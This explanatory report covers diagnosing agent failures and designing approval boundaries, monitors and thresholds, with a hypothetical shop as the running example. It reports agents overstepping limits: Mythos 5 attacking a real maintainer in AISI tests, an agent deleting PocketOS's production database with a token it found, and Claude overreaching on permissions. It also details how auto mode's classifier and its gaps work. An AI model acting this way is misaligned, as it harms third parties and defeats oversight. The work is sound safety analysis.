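The most useful methods explain their answers. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes constraints a correct run should satisfy, checks them at every step, and logs each violation with the evidence. A language model then uses this log to choose the critical step and the type of failure. At the shop, one constraint might be that an agent must find out who uses a table before deleting from it. The log would show a violation at step 3, with the evidence that no earlier action had checked who uses the table.

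Barke and colleagues hand-labelled 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task and tested the program on them. It located the critical step 75% better on average than earlier methods. The score may still be modest, since a rise from 20% to 35% is a 75% improvement. The listed violations are a greater benefit, because an engineer can dispute them but has no basis for agreeing or disagreeing with a step number alone.

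**An automatic diagnosis can show engineers where to start reading, but it is too unreliable to justify a change by itself.** If the shop's failures resembled the harder Who&When runs, engineers who repaired whichever step the program named would pick the wrong one about 70% of the time. They should start at the named step, read backwards because the program's wrong guesses tend to come after the actual mistake, and test the suspected cause before acting on it.

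### Reconstructing an incident

When an agent may have harmed someone, investigators have to establish what happened and what would have prevented it. They freeze the record, build a timeline, find the first wrong step and replay the run with one change. AISI followed all of these steps after an incident in its own tests in July 2026.

AISI had set agents a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had terminated every run and isolated the machines involved.

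Stopping the runs limits the harm and prevents the agents from adding to the evidence or altering it. An investigator should then copy the logs, suspend any automatic deletion, and record the exact versions of the model, prompts and tools. The investigator should also quickly copy any evidence on other people's systems. Some of the material AISI's agents left behind was on GitHub, and AISI and GitHub worked together to remove it.

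The timeline should cover every run that could be connected to the incident, including those that raised no alarm. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. Using automated scans and expert reading, it found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. The first was on 25 July, three days before the alert. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

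In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In another run, an agent left public messages and account details that agents in later runs found and used. An investigator who read only the record of a later run would have seen the agent use an account without learning where the account details came from.

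The reviewer next looks for the first wrong step, the earliest point at which the agent should have acted differently given the information it had. In AISI's case, a faulty prompt cannot fully explain the misbehaviour. In some runs it led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

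The reasoning traces point to a bad inference. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes one in which the agent judged that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it still treated the developers there as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues later asked Mythos 5 directly whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for saying no. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool. Many human programmers use such tools, so the file isn't evidence either way. Some answers even treated the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although the model was released in June of that year.

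### Replaying the run with one change

A suspected cause remains a guess until someone changes it and sees whether the outcome changes. The shop would restore its run to the moment before step 2, change one thing and let the agent continue. Models don't respond identically every time, so the shop has to run both the original and the changed version repeatedly. Suppose the agent tries to delete the table in 18 of 20 unchanged replays. If giving it the page that says the live shop uses the table reduces that to 3 of 20, the missing page was probably a cause. If a general reminder to be careful only reduces it to 17, the reminder made little or no difference.

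Replays must not access the live database. Vispute and Kadam propose mock replay, which tests a new model or prompt on data from past runs without access to the live systems. However, a changed agent may take an action that has no recorded result. AISI addressed this problem by having another model invent realistic results, based on the original transcripts and with no internet connection.

AISI's replays started just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. By then the harness had replaced the agent's earlier messages with a summary, as it does in any long run. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to this summary, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With each edited summary, they let the agent continue for up to 50 turns and, separately, asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the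 task's scope.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

These results rule out the explanation that the agent merely lacked information. They also suggest that instructions should state prohibitions explicitly. Giving the agent facts from which it could have worked out its limits had no visible effect on what it did, while a plain prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. That is still not reliable enough for actions that nobody can undo.

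Mythos 5 said more often as the attack went on that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers also checked whether anything in the replays gave it good reason to think so. They gave another model, Claude Opus 5, only the tool calls and results from 25 replays and asked whether the evidence linked the maintainer to the exercise. Opus 5 judged that the evidence pointed against a link in 18 replays, was neutral in 6, and supported a link in 1. The shop could run the same check, leaving out the agent's reasoning so that it doesn't influence the investigator.

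Other models besides Mythos 5 were also at fault. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models in their main analysis, and six of them often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. Only three models showed a clear gap when asked just whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, possibly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

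The replays leave several questions open:

- **How the attack began.** The agent had already chosen its target when the replays started, so they test what would have stopped it and cannot establish what set it off.
- **What the original summary contributed.** It had misleadingly described real people as "personas". The researchers removed such wording from every version, and the attack continued, so the wording was not necessary. They did not measure how much it had encouraged the agent.
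- **Which clarification matters most.** The researchers averaged over random combinations of edits, which shows the effect of adding more information but not the effect of each piece.
- **Why the model reasons this way.** The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect.

The replays were also simulations, and an agent that realises this may behave differently. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of simulated tool results in only 9% of the replays. GPT-6 Astra suspected simulation so often that the researchers left that model out of the main analysis.

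AISI built 100 other simulated challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of these runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. The behaviour was clearly not limited to one run, but all the evidence comes from cybersecurity tasks, so it is little help in estimating how often an agent that maintains a shop's database would do anything similar.

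But the underlying mistake can also occur in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed awareness of being in a simulation 0.76% of the time during real internal use. At that rate, the agent might be treating live customers as test data in about 8 of the shop's 1,000 daily runs. An investigator who finds "this is only a test" in a trace should check whether the agent had any evidence for it, and should count the action as a real failure if the agent had none.

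## Deciding which actions must stop for approval

The escalation boundary has to stop commands that can't be undone, such as deleting a table, before they run. Replaying the run afterward can show why the agent issued the command, but it can't restore the data. The boundary also has to let nearly everything else through. To draw it, the team must choose which events trigger a stop and what the system does when one occurs.

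### What can trigger a stop

The simplest trigger is the class of action. Actions that can't be undone, reach people outside the organisation, or spend money usually deserve a stop. A program can recognise many of these from the command, so this trigger works even when the agent's reasoning is wrong. Sometimes the program also needs to look up the target. A `git push`, which copies code to a shared repository, is routine if the repository is private to the team and a leak if it is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check that determines whether the repository is private or public before the push runs.

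An ordinary action can also exceed the authority that someone granted. In one incident inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The escalation boundary can detect this by comparing the action with the recorded permission. It needs a separate rule for passwords and access tokens that an agent finds while working. A database will accept a valid administrator's password from anyone, so checking only the password would let the agent act as an administrator without authorisation.

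Nobody can write a rule for every harmful combination of permitted actions. For example, an agent might export a customer table and then contact an unfamiliar web address, both of which it is allowed to do. A monitor that scores the whole run can flag this combination, but it will also flag some harmless runs and miss some harmful ones, in proportions that depend on the threshold.

The agent's own uncertainty is the easiest trigger to set up, since the shop only has to tell the agent to ask when it is unsure. This can catch a vague request that breaks no rule. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask, as when the shop's agent wrote that every row "must be test data". A better version requires the agent to show where the target of a destructive command came from. Anthropic gives the example of a user who said "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the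 closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. The command should wait for approval unless the user specified the target or an ownership check identified it.

One refusal may be a false alarm, but several in a row, even minor ones, suggest that the agent is trying variations on something it shouldn't do, or that the task can't be finished within the limits set for the agent. A trigger based on repeated refusals depends on the other triggers, because it never fires in a run where every action goes through.

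A budget of time, actions or money catches runs that go wrong without any alarming action, such as an agent that repeats a failing query for hours. The shop's runs usually last seven minutes, so one that reaches 21 minutes is worth checking. Budgets don't catch quick mistakes, but a cap on how much one command may change can help with those. In another incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. A cap of 100 pods would have stopped that without having to judge what the user wanted.

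### Four ways to respond

Instead of waiting for a person, the system can **refuse the action and let the agent try another way**. The harness returns the refusal and the reason in place of the tool's result, and the agent carries on. This takes seconds and interrupts nobody, so it suits triggers with many false alarms. However, the agent's next attempt may be worse. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude's fallback was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A refusal should therefore include an instruction not to look for a way around the restriction, and it should count towards the limit on repeated refusals.

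The system can **ask a person** and hold that one action until a reviewer decides. This is right when the action is sometimes legitimate and the deciding fact is outside the record, such as whether the data team wants certain rows deleted. Review is slow, and a reviewer can consider only a limited number of cases carefully.

**Pausing the run** stops everything, including subagents, and saves the state so that the run can resume. A pause is appropriate when the doubt is about the run as a whole, for instance when a monitor finds something odd in the reasoning. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, lists two kinds of pause, one immediate and one that lets the current step finish. An immediate pause can leave a change half made, but letting the step finish can allow the agent to complete a harmful action. The shop should pause at once if it suspects harm,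 and after the current step if the agent has only run over its budget.

The last response is to **end the run** permanently. It fits cases where nobody should trust what the agent does next, such as when it has tried to switch off its own logging. The shop also has to cancel the run's passwords and stop any scripts it started, since both can stay active after the agent stops. Then someone must deal with the unfinished work.

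### When nobody is there to answer

Agents often run at night, when a request for approval may wait for hours. **Silence should never count as approval.** The action stays on hold, and the agent may continue with work that doesn't depend on it. If no one answers by a set time, the request expires and the agent reports what it left undone.

Approvals can also be out of date. Suppose the agent asks at 23:00 to delete all 1,840 rows in a table, and an engineer approves at 09:00, when the table has 1,902. The engineer approved deleting only 1,840 rows, so the system should ask again.

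Waiting for approval can also do harm. A faulty job might fill the shop's disk by morning and take the website down. The shop can authorize the agent in advance to take one reversible emergency step, such as suspending the job, while still forbidding it to delete the job's files.

If the monitor or the approval system fails, any action that needs a check should wait, as it would if the reviewer were absent.

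### How auto mode draws the boundary

Claude Code used to ask its user for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Auto mode changes that boundary by having a classifier make most of the approval decisions. Anthropic described the design in detail in March 2026, and in August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

The system sorts actions into three tiers, as Anthropic explains:

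| Tier | Actions | Check before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading files, searching, changing the plan, and anything the user's own rules allow | None |
| 2 | Writing or editing files inside the project | None, because the user can review the changes in version control |
| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new subagents, and changes to files elsewhere | The classifier |

Tier 1 has an exception for broad rules. Some users had written rules that allowed any Python script, which in practice allows anything, because a script can delete files or send data. Auto mode disables such rules, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply.

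In tier 3, the classifier works in two stages, which both receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The first is a quick filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the same model runs on the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

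The classifier has to judge what a command would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands, it treats them as one action. The classifier then goes through the block rules, their exceptions and finally what the user asked for.

More than twenty default rules block four kinds of action: destroying or leaking data, weakening security (for example by disabling logs), acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The exceptions are narrow, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.

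Many of these rules depend on a trust boundary, a list of the places that count as inside the organisation. By default, the list contains only the code repository the user is working in, but users can add their company's storage, internal services and other repositories. Until the shop added its own backup server, for example, the classifier could treat an export to that server as a leak. A short list therefore causes false alarms, but a careless addition can let data leak.

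In August, Anthropic described a stricter category, hard denials, which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. The classifier therefore doesn't have to judge whether the user has consented in the worst cases. Sending code or secrets outside the organisation is a hard denial by default, and a company can add others. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

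Another addition gives the classifier information that isn't in the command itself. Before the agent runs a git command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the current state of the repository, which shows what could be lost. At the shop, the equivalent would be the table's row count and the time the live site last read it.

### Checks at the hand-over to a subagent

Delegation could defeat these checks, because a subagent receives its task from the main agent, and that task appears where the user's message would normally be. If the shop's main agent told a subagent to "delete every row of `customers_test`", a classifier monitoring only the subagent would find an explicit order for that deletion, even if the user never asked for it.

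Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates a task, while the user's words are still available for comparison, and the classifier can block the delegation. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews all its actions before the results go back, because a subagent with a sound task might have come across hostile instructions on a web page. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning for the main agent but doesn't discard the results.

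A warning is a weak response for the shop because the main agent could read it and still rely on a bad export. The shop should make the hand-over fail if the classifier flags a subagent that made or deleted a backup.

### After a refusal

When auto mode blocks an action, it normally lets the agent try again, with instructions to find a safer path and not work around the block. If the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the model stops and the user takes over the decisions. In runs with no screen for asking the user, the system ends the process instead.

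At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a classifier raises 20 false alarms in about 5,000 actions on average. A run that reaches 20 alarms within a few hundred actions probably has a real problem, or else the classifier is misclassifying that kind of task, and either possibility justifies review by a person.

### How often auto mode was wrong

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions: real tool calls by its employees' agents, real actions that went beyond what the user wanted (which Anthropic calls "overeager"), and artificial attempts to leak data.

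| Measure | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only actions that the quick filter has blocked, so it can release those but cannot catch any that the filter let through. Adding it therefore lowers false positives but can only increase misses. Judging by the figures, it released about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had caught.

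If these rates applied to the shop's 40,000 daily actions, of which roughly four are harmful, the quick filter alone would block about 3,400 harmless actions a day and miss a harmful one about every four days. With both stages, the shop would have only 160 false alarms a day but would miss a harmful action on about two days in three. Using both stages is a good choice if most harmful actions can be repaired, but a poor one if they destroy customer records.

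The 17% is also uncertain because it represents 9 of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. All three sets concern programming, not the upkeep of a shop's database, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

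Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic considers it a large improvement for users who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but possibly a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August, the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The shop should follow that advice for permanent deletions.

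### Loose consent and specific consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed code changes. The agent then tried a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code, although the user had never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that one approval as a standing permission.

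Anthropic already instructs the classifier to count anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised. It tried rewording the instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The problem is probably hard because ordinary requests leave most details open. An agent would be useless if it needed explicit consent to every detail, but if it fills them in itself, it will sometimes choose a dangerous one.

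The shop's request shows how wide the gap can be:

| | What the engineer asked for | What the agent tried to do |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Clear out", which could mean hide, archive or delete | Delete permanently |
| Target | "Test customers" | The table `customers_test` |
| Extent | Only "stale" ones | Every row |

A hurried reader could easily accept the command, because both sides are about removing test customers. Before a permanent deletion, the shop should show a person the exact command and the number of rows, rather than have a classifier decide whether the request is close enough. It should store the approval with that command and allow it to be used only once. Deleting another table later would need a separate approval.

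### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes booking, payment and customer-record software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when mismatched login details blocked it.

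The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it allowed any action in the account. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups stored on the same volume.

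The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

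Railway later recovered the data, on 27 April according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the command took effect at once with no way to undo it, although the same deletion through Railway's website would have allowed 48 hours to reverse it. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both companies have a stake in where the blame falls, but they agree that the token could do far more than its job required.

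Each kind of trigger would have fared differently:

| Trigger | Would it have fired? |
|---|---|
| The agent's uncertainty | It should have, before the deletion. By its own later account, the agent guessed that the command would affect only staging |
| Action beyond the authority granted | Yes, when the agent took a token from an unrelated file |
| A monitor's score | Probably, at the search for a token and again at the deletion, since auto mode's default rules cover both |
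| Class of action | Yes, at the deletion, if the rule covered commands sent straight to Railway |
| Repeated refusals | No, because Railway accepted the deletion |
| A used-up budget | No, because the deletion took nine seconds |

The authority trigger would have been the best place to stop. It would have fired before the agent had the means to delete anything, and an engineer could have judged the case without knowing how Railway stores its volumes.

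A rule about the class of action could easily have failed here, because the agent deleted the storage volume with `curl`, a general program for sending web requests. A rule that looked only at tool names would have let that through. Rules written in prompts have a similar weakness. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive git commands without a request, and said it had broken that instruction. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so on a literal reading the instruction didn't apply. The agent also gave this explanation after the fact, which makes it weak evidence of why it acted. A rule should describe the effect it forbids, whatever tool produces it.

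Crane concluded that prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the service receiving the command has to enforce the limit. Railway did this in an unusual way, by giving deletions by command the same 48-hour delay as those on its website instead of adding an approval step. That moved the action out of the irreversible class, so a mistake can now be undone rather than taking a weekend to fix.

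The shop can copy this approach. If its agents make 50 deletions a day and the database can keep 40 of them recoverable for 48 hours, a person has to approve or reject only the other 10. The agent's password must not allow it to permanently erase the recoverable data before the 48 hours are up.

### Failing the task sooner than breaking the rules

PocketOS's agent met an obstacle and removed what seemed to be in the way. A vendor can also try to train models not to do this. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own MAI models. Hennis's *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (2026) summarises the draft as requiring a model to fail its task if it could succeed only by meaningfully violating the code. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*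 (2026), a model would also have to count any violation as a failure.

Refusing an action and letting the agent try again has a weakness when the agent treats an unfinished task as the worst outcome, because it then has a reason to work around every refusal. An agent has a reason to stop and report instead if it treats breaking a rule as worse than leaving the task unfinished.

Other clauses in the draft match triggers on the shop's list. Long autonomous work needs an agreed stopping condition, and the model may not continue past it or restart without new authorisation. The model must show someone any lasting change before making it. Files, web pages and tool output carry no authority by default. By the same logic, an agent that finds a token in a file still needs authorisation to use it.

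Microsoft was not using the draft code in training when it published it, and planned a revised version to guide the models it develops from 2027. Hennis points out that the code covers only MAI models, not the others that Microsoft hosts, and that Microsoft does not present it as a guarantee of how models perform today. Even a model trained on the code would sometimes violate it, so the shop would still need limits that the agent cannot override.

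If the shop's managers judge agents only by how many tasks they finish, an engineer will be tempted to loosen the boundary whenever a run stops. The shop should therefore count "stopped because the rules did not allow it" as a separate and acceptable result.

### A boundary for the shop

The table below is a first version for the shop's database agents, and its numbers are starting points. If an event fits more than one row, the strictest response applies. The database and the outgoing mail server enforce the table's limits that apply to them, so those limits hold even if an agent bypasses its usual tools. Auto mode's limit of 20 refusals would be half the actions in a typical run at the shop, so the table uses 5. The limits on time and actions are three times the usual amount, and time spent waiting for a reviewer doesn't count toward the time limit.

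| Event | Response | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data within the agent's permission | Go ahead | No one | – |
| Change that staff can undo for 48 hours, up to 2,000 rows | Go ahead | No one | – |
| The same kind of change to more than 2,000 rows | Ask | Owner of the table | Refuse after 24 hours |
| Permanent deletion of any size | Ask, with the exact command and row count | Owner of the table | Refuse after 24 hours |
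| Message to customers, or anything public | Ask, with the full text | Head of customer service | Refuse after 24 hours |
| Any spending | Ask, with the amount | Budget holder | Refuse after 24 hours |
| Customer data or passwords leaving the shop | Always refuse | No one can approve it for an agent | Refusal stands |
| Action beyond the permission in the record | Refuse and let the agent try another way | No one | Refusal stands |
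| Password or token that the shop did not issue to this agent | Pause at once | Security staff | End after 24 hours |
| Attempt to change logs, monitors or the agent's own permissions | End the run | Security staff review it afterwards | The run stays ended |
| Monitor's score above the threshold | Pause at once | Engineer on call | End after 24 hours |
| Target of a change that the agent inferred and did not verify | Ask | Person who gave the instruction | Refuse after 24 hours |
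| 3 refusals in a row, or 5 in a run | Pause at once | Person who gave the instruction | End after 24 hours |
| 21 minutes or 120 actions | Pause after the current step | Person who gave the instruction | End after 24 hours |

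## Setting the threshold numbers

The shop's boundary pauses a run when a monitor's score passes a threshold, which still needs a number. Reviewers get more alarms than they can read if the threshold is too low, and harmful actions go through if it is too high. A short calculation with four quantities gives a starting point.

### The basic rule

Suppose an action has a probability p of causing harm, and the harm would cost the shop L dollars. A review costs c, and a reviewer who sees a harmful action catches it with probability r. If the shop lets the action go ahead, it loses pL on average. If it asks for a review, it pays c and still loses (1 − r)pL on average, because the reviewer misses some harmful actions. A review is therefore worth its cost when c + (1 − r)pL < pL, which simplifies to:

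p > c / (rL)

Three minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour costs $5. If the harm would cost $10,000 and the reviewer catches everything, the threshold probability of harm is 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05%, or 1 action in 2,000. The threshold rises to about 0.37% if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, the rate Anthropic measured among paid testers.

The threshold rises because a weak reviewer prevents less harm per review, so fewer reviews are worth paying for. The shop is still worse off than it would be with a perfect reviewer. An action with a 1% risk costs it $100 on average with no review, $91 with the weak reviewer and $5 with the perfect one.

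L is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. The shop should use the average loss, which can be far above the typical one. If nine in ten wrong deletions cost $1,000 to repair and one in ten costs $91,000, the average is $10,000. If the shop used the typical $1,000 instead, it would set its threshold ten times too high.

Making an action reversible lowers L. If a 48-hour recovery period cuts the loss from a wrong deletion to $200, the threshold for a perfect reviewer rises to 2.5%. A permanent loss of $1 million gives a threshold of 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000. No monitor is likely to estimate such a small probability reliably, so the shop's boundary requires approval for every permanent deletion, whatever its score. At ten permanent deletions a day, the reviews cost $50.

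The formula also leaves out two costs of reviewing. One is delay, which the shop can add to c. The other is harmless work that the reviewer wrongly refuses. If a reviewer refuses a fraction f of harmless actions and each refusal wastes W dollars, the rule becomes:

p > (c + fW) / (rL + fW)

With f = 5% and W = $200, the threshold for a reviewer who catches everything triples, from 0.05% to 0.15%.

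### The reject option and learning to defer

The rule has a long history in pattern recognition. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces models that may decline to answer back to two papers from 1970, one of them by Chow. In Chow's setting, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and a fixed amount c for declining. The best policy, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) calls Chow's rule, is to answer only when the chance of being wrong is below c. This is the shop's rule with L = 1 and a reviewer who is always right.

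*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) drops the assumption of a perfect reviewer. A model should hand a case to an expert when its own expected error is higher than the expert's, with allowance for an added charge for asking. At the shop, the expected loss is pL without a review and (1 − r)pL with one. Adding the charge c to the second and comparing the two gives the formula above.

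They also show that a model trained without regard to its expert can waste effort learning to handle cases that the expert would have got right anyway. The shop's r should therefore depend on the type of action. The owner of a table may catch 80% of wrong deletions from it but only 10% of suspicious network requests. With the same c and L, the thresholds would be about 0.06% for deletions and 0.5% for network requests.

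Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish declining because a case is ambiguous, meaning the model cannot tell the possible answers apart, from declining because it is novel, meaning the input is unlike anything in the training data. The formula deals only with ambiguity, since an uncertain monitor can give a middling p. A monitor may give a confident but meaningless score to a tool it has never seen, so the shop should send a new tool's first actions to a reviewer whatever their scores.

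### How many alarms would be real

About 4 of the shop's 40,000 daily actions are harmful, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. The table is based on the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode's classifier and an assumed three minutes of a person's time per alarm.

| | Both stages | Quick filter alone |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| Miss rate | 17% | 6.6% |
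| False alarms a day | 160 | 3,400 |
| Harmful actions flagged a day | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 2% | 0.1% |
| Review time a day | 8 hours | 170 hours |

With both stages, the 163 alarms a day would occupy one person full-time, compared with 21 people for the 3,400 alarms from the quick filter alone. These figures are only an illustration, because the two error rates come from different sets of actions, and nobody has measured both on one stream of work like the shop's.

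The share of real alarms is low mostly because harmful actions are rare. If 40 of the shop's daily actions were harmful instead of 4, about 17% of the two-stage classifier's alarms would be real, with no change in its error rates.

An average can also make a low threshold look better than it is. The two-stage classifier already flags most of the harmful actions, so moving to the quick filter adds 3,240 alarms a day but only about 0.4 harmful actions. The added alarms have a 0.013% chance of being real, which is below the 0.05% threshold for a perfect reviewer, even though the average for all the quick filter's alarms is above it, at about 0.11%. The shop would pay about $39,000 in reviews for each extra harmful action it flagged. That is worth paying if the harm costs $100,000 and the reviewer catches it, but not if the harm costs $10,000.

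### How small risks add up over a run

A small false-alarm rate per action can become a large one over a whole run. If each action has a 0.4% chance of raising a false alarm and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a 40-action run is 1 − 0.996⁴⁰, or about 15%. At the quick filter's rate of 8.5%, the chance is 97%, so using that filter alone would interrupt almost every run.

The 15% estimate can be roughly checked against data from Gusto, an Anthropic customer, which found that about 10% of its sessions included a denial by the classifier. A 0.4% rate would produce that share in sessions of about 26 checked actions. Session lengths vary and some denials were presumably correct, so the agreement shows only that the estimate is in the right range.

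The risk of harm adds up in the same way. Suppose each of the 40 actions has a 0.04% risk of causing harm. Each action passes a 0.05% threshold, but the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.9996⁴⁰, or about 1.6%. If each harm costs $10,000, the expected loss for the run is about $160.

Reviewing the actions one at a time would cost 40 × $5 = $200, so the basic rule correctly lets each of them pass. But the rule doesn't account for reviews that cover many actions at once. A 12-minute review of the whole plan costs $20 and pays for itself if it prevents an eighth of the expected harm.

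The shop therefore needs **a limit on the whole run** as well as on each action. For a $20 review by a perfect reviewer, the basic rule gives a limit of 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2%. The shop should first add up the estimated risks of the planned actions and ask for a review if the total is above 0.2%. After approval, it should keep a running total of the risks of actions that the plan didn't include. This total is most useful while earlier changes can still be undone, because a review can't reverse a permanent deletion.

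The 1.6% also assumes that the risks are independent. If all 40 risks come from one mistaken belief, such as which table holds test data, the run's risk could be as low as 0.04%. In general, the run's risk lies between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks.

Adding up separate risks can also underestimate the total, because some harm arises only from the combination. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. A monitor that scores only the email may detect nothing wrong.

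Their experiments show that limiting the share of harmful steps can fail to reduce the share of runs that include harm. They used 984 recorded runs from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B, on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in which tool results may contain hostile instructions. One gate kept the share of harmful steps within a budget of 5%. For Qwen2.5, only 2.7% of steps were harmful, but 13.3% of runs still included harm, the same as with no gate. The gate didn't help because one harmful action in a run of 40 is a rate of only 2.5%, which is within the budget.

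### Making a score mean what it says

All these calculations assume that the monitor is calibrated, so a score of 0.05% means a 0.05% chance of harm. A monitor can rank every harmful action above every harmless one and still be poorly calibrated, for example if its probabilities are ten times too low.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar conclusion for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one. The extra loss from bad hand-over decisions depends on how well calibrated the small model's estimate of its own success is, and confident but wrong predictions do the most damage.

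To check calibration, the shop can group past actions by score and count the harmful ones in each group. If the scores are calibrated, about 10 of 20,000 actions with scores near 0.05% will be harmful. If the count is 30, the shop should read a score of 0.05% as 0.15%. This takes a lot of labelled data, so the shop can probably check only a few broad bands of scores.

A more systematic repair is to fit a curve that turns raw scores into probabilities. One baseline in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates the chance of success as σ(az + b), where z is the average probability the model gave to the words it wrote during a run. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and a and b are fitted to past runs.

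A team that uses a vendor's model without further training should compute the threshold outside the agent instead of giving the agent the costs and letting it decide when to ask. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested language models on this decision and found them miscalibrated and inconsistent. Overconfident models acted on predictions they should have escalated, and underconfident ones escalated decisions they could have handled. Stating the costs in the prompt had no effect by itself but helped reasoning models that also had extra time to think. Training on worked examples of the decision worked best, producing near-optimal choices even in subject areas left out of the training.

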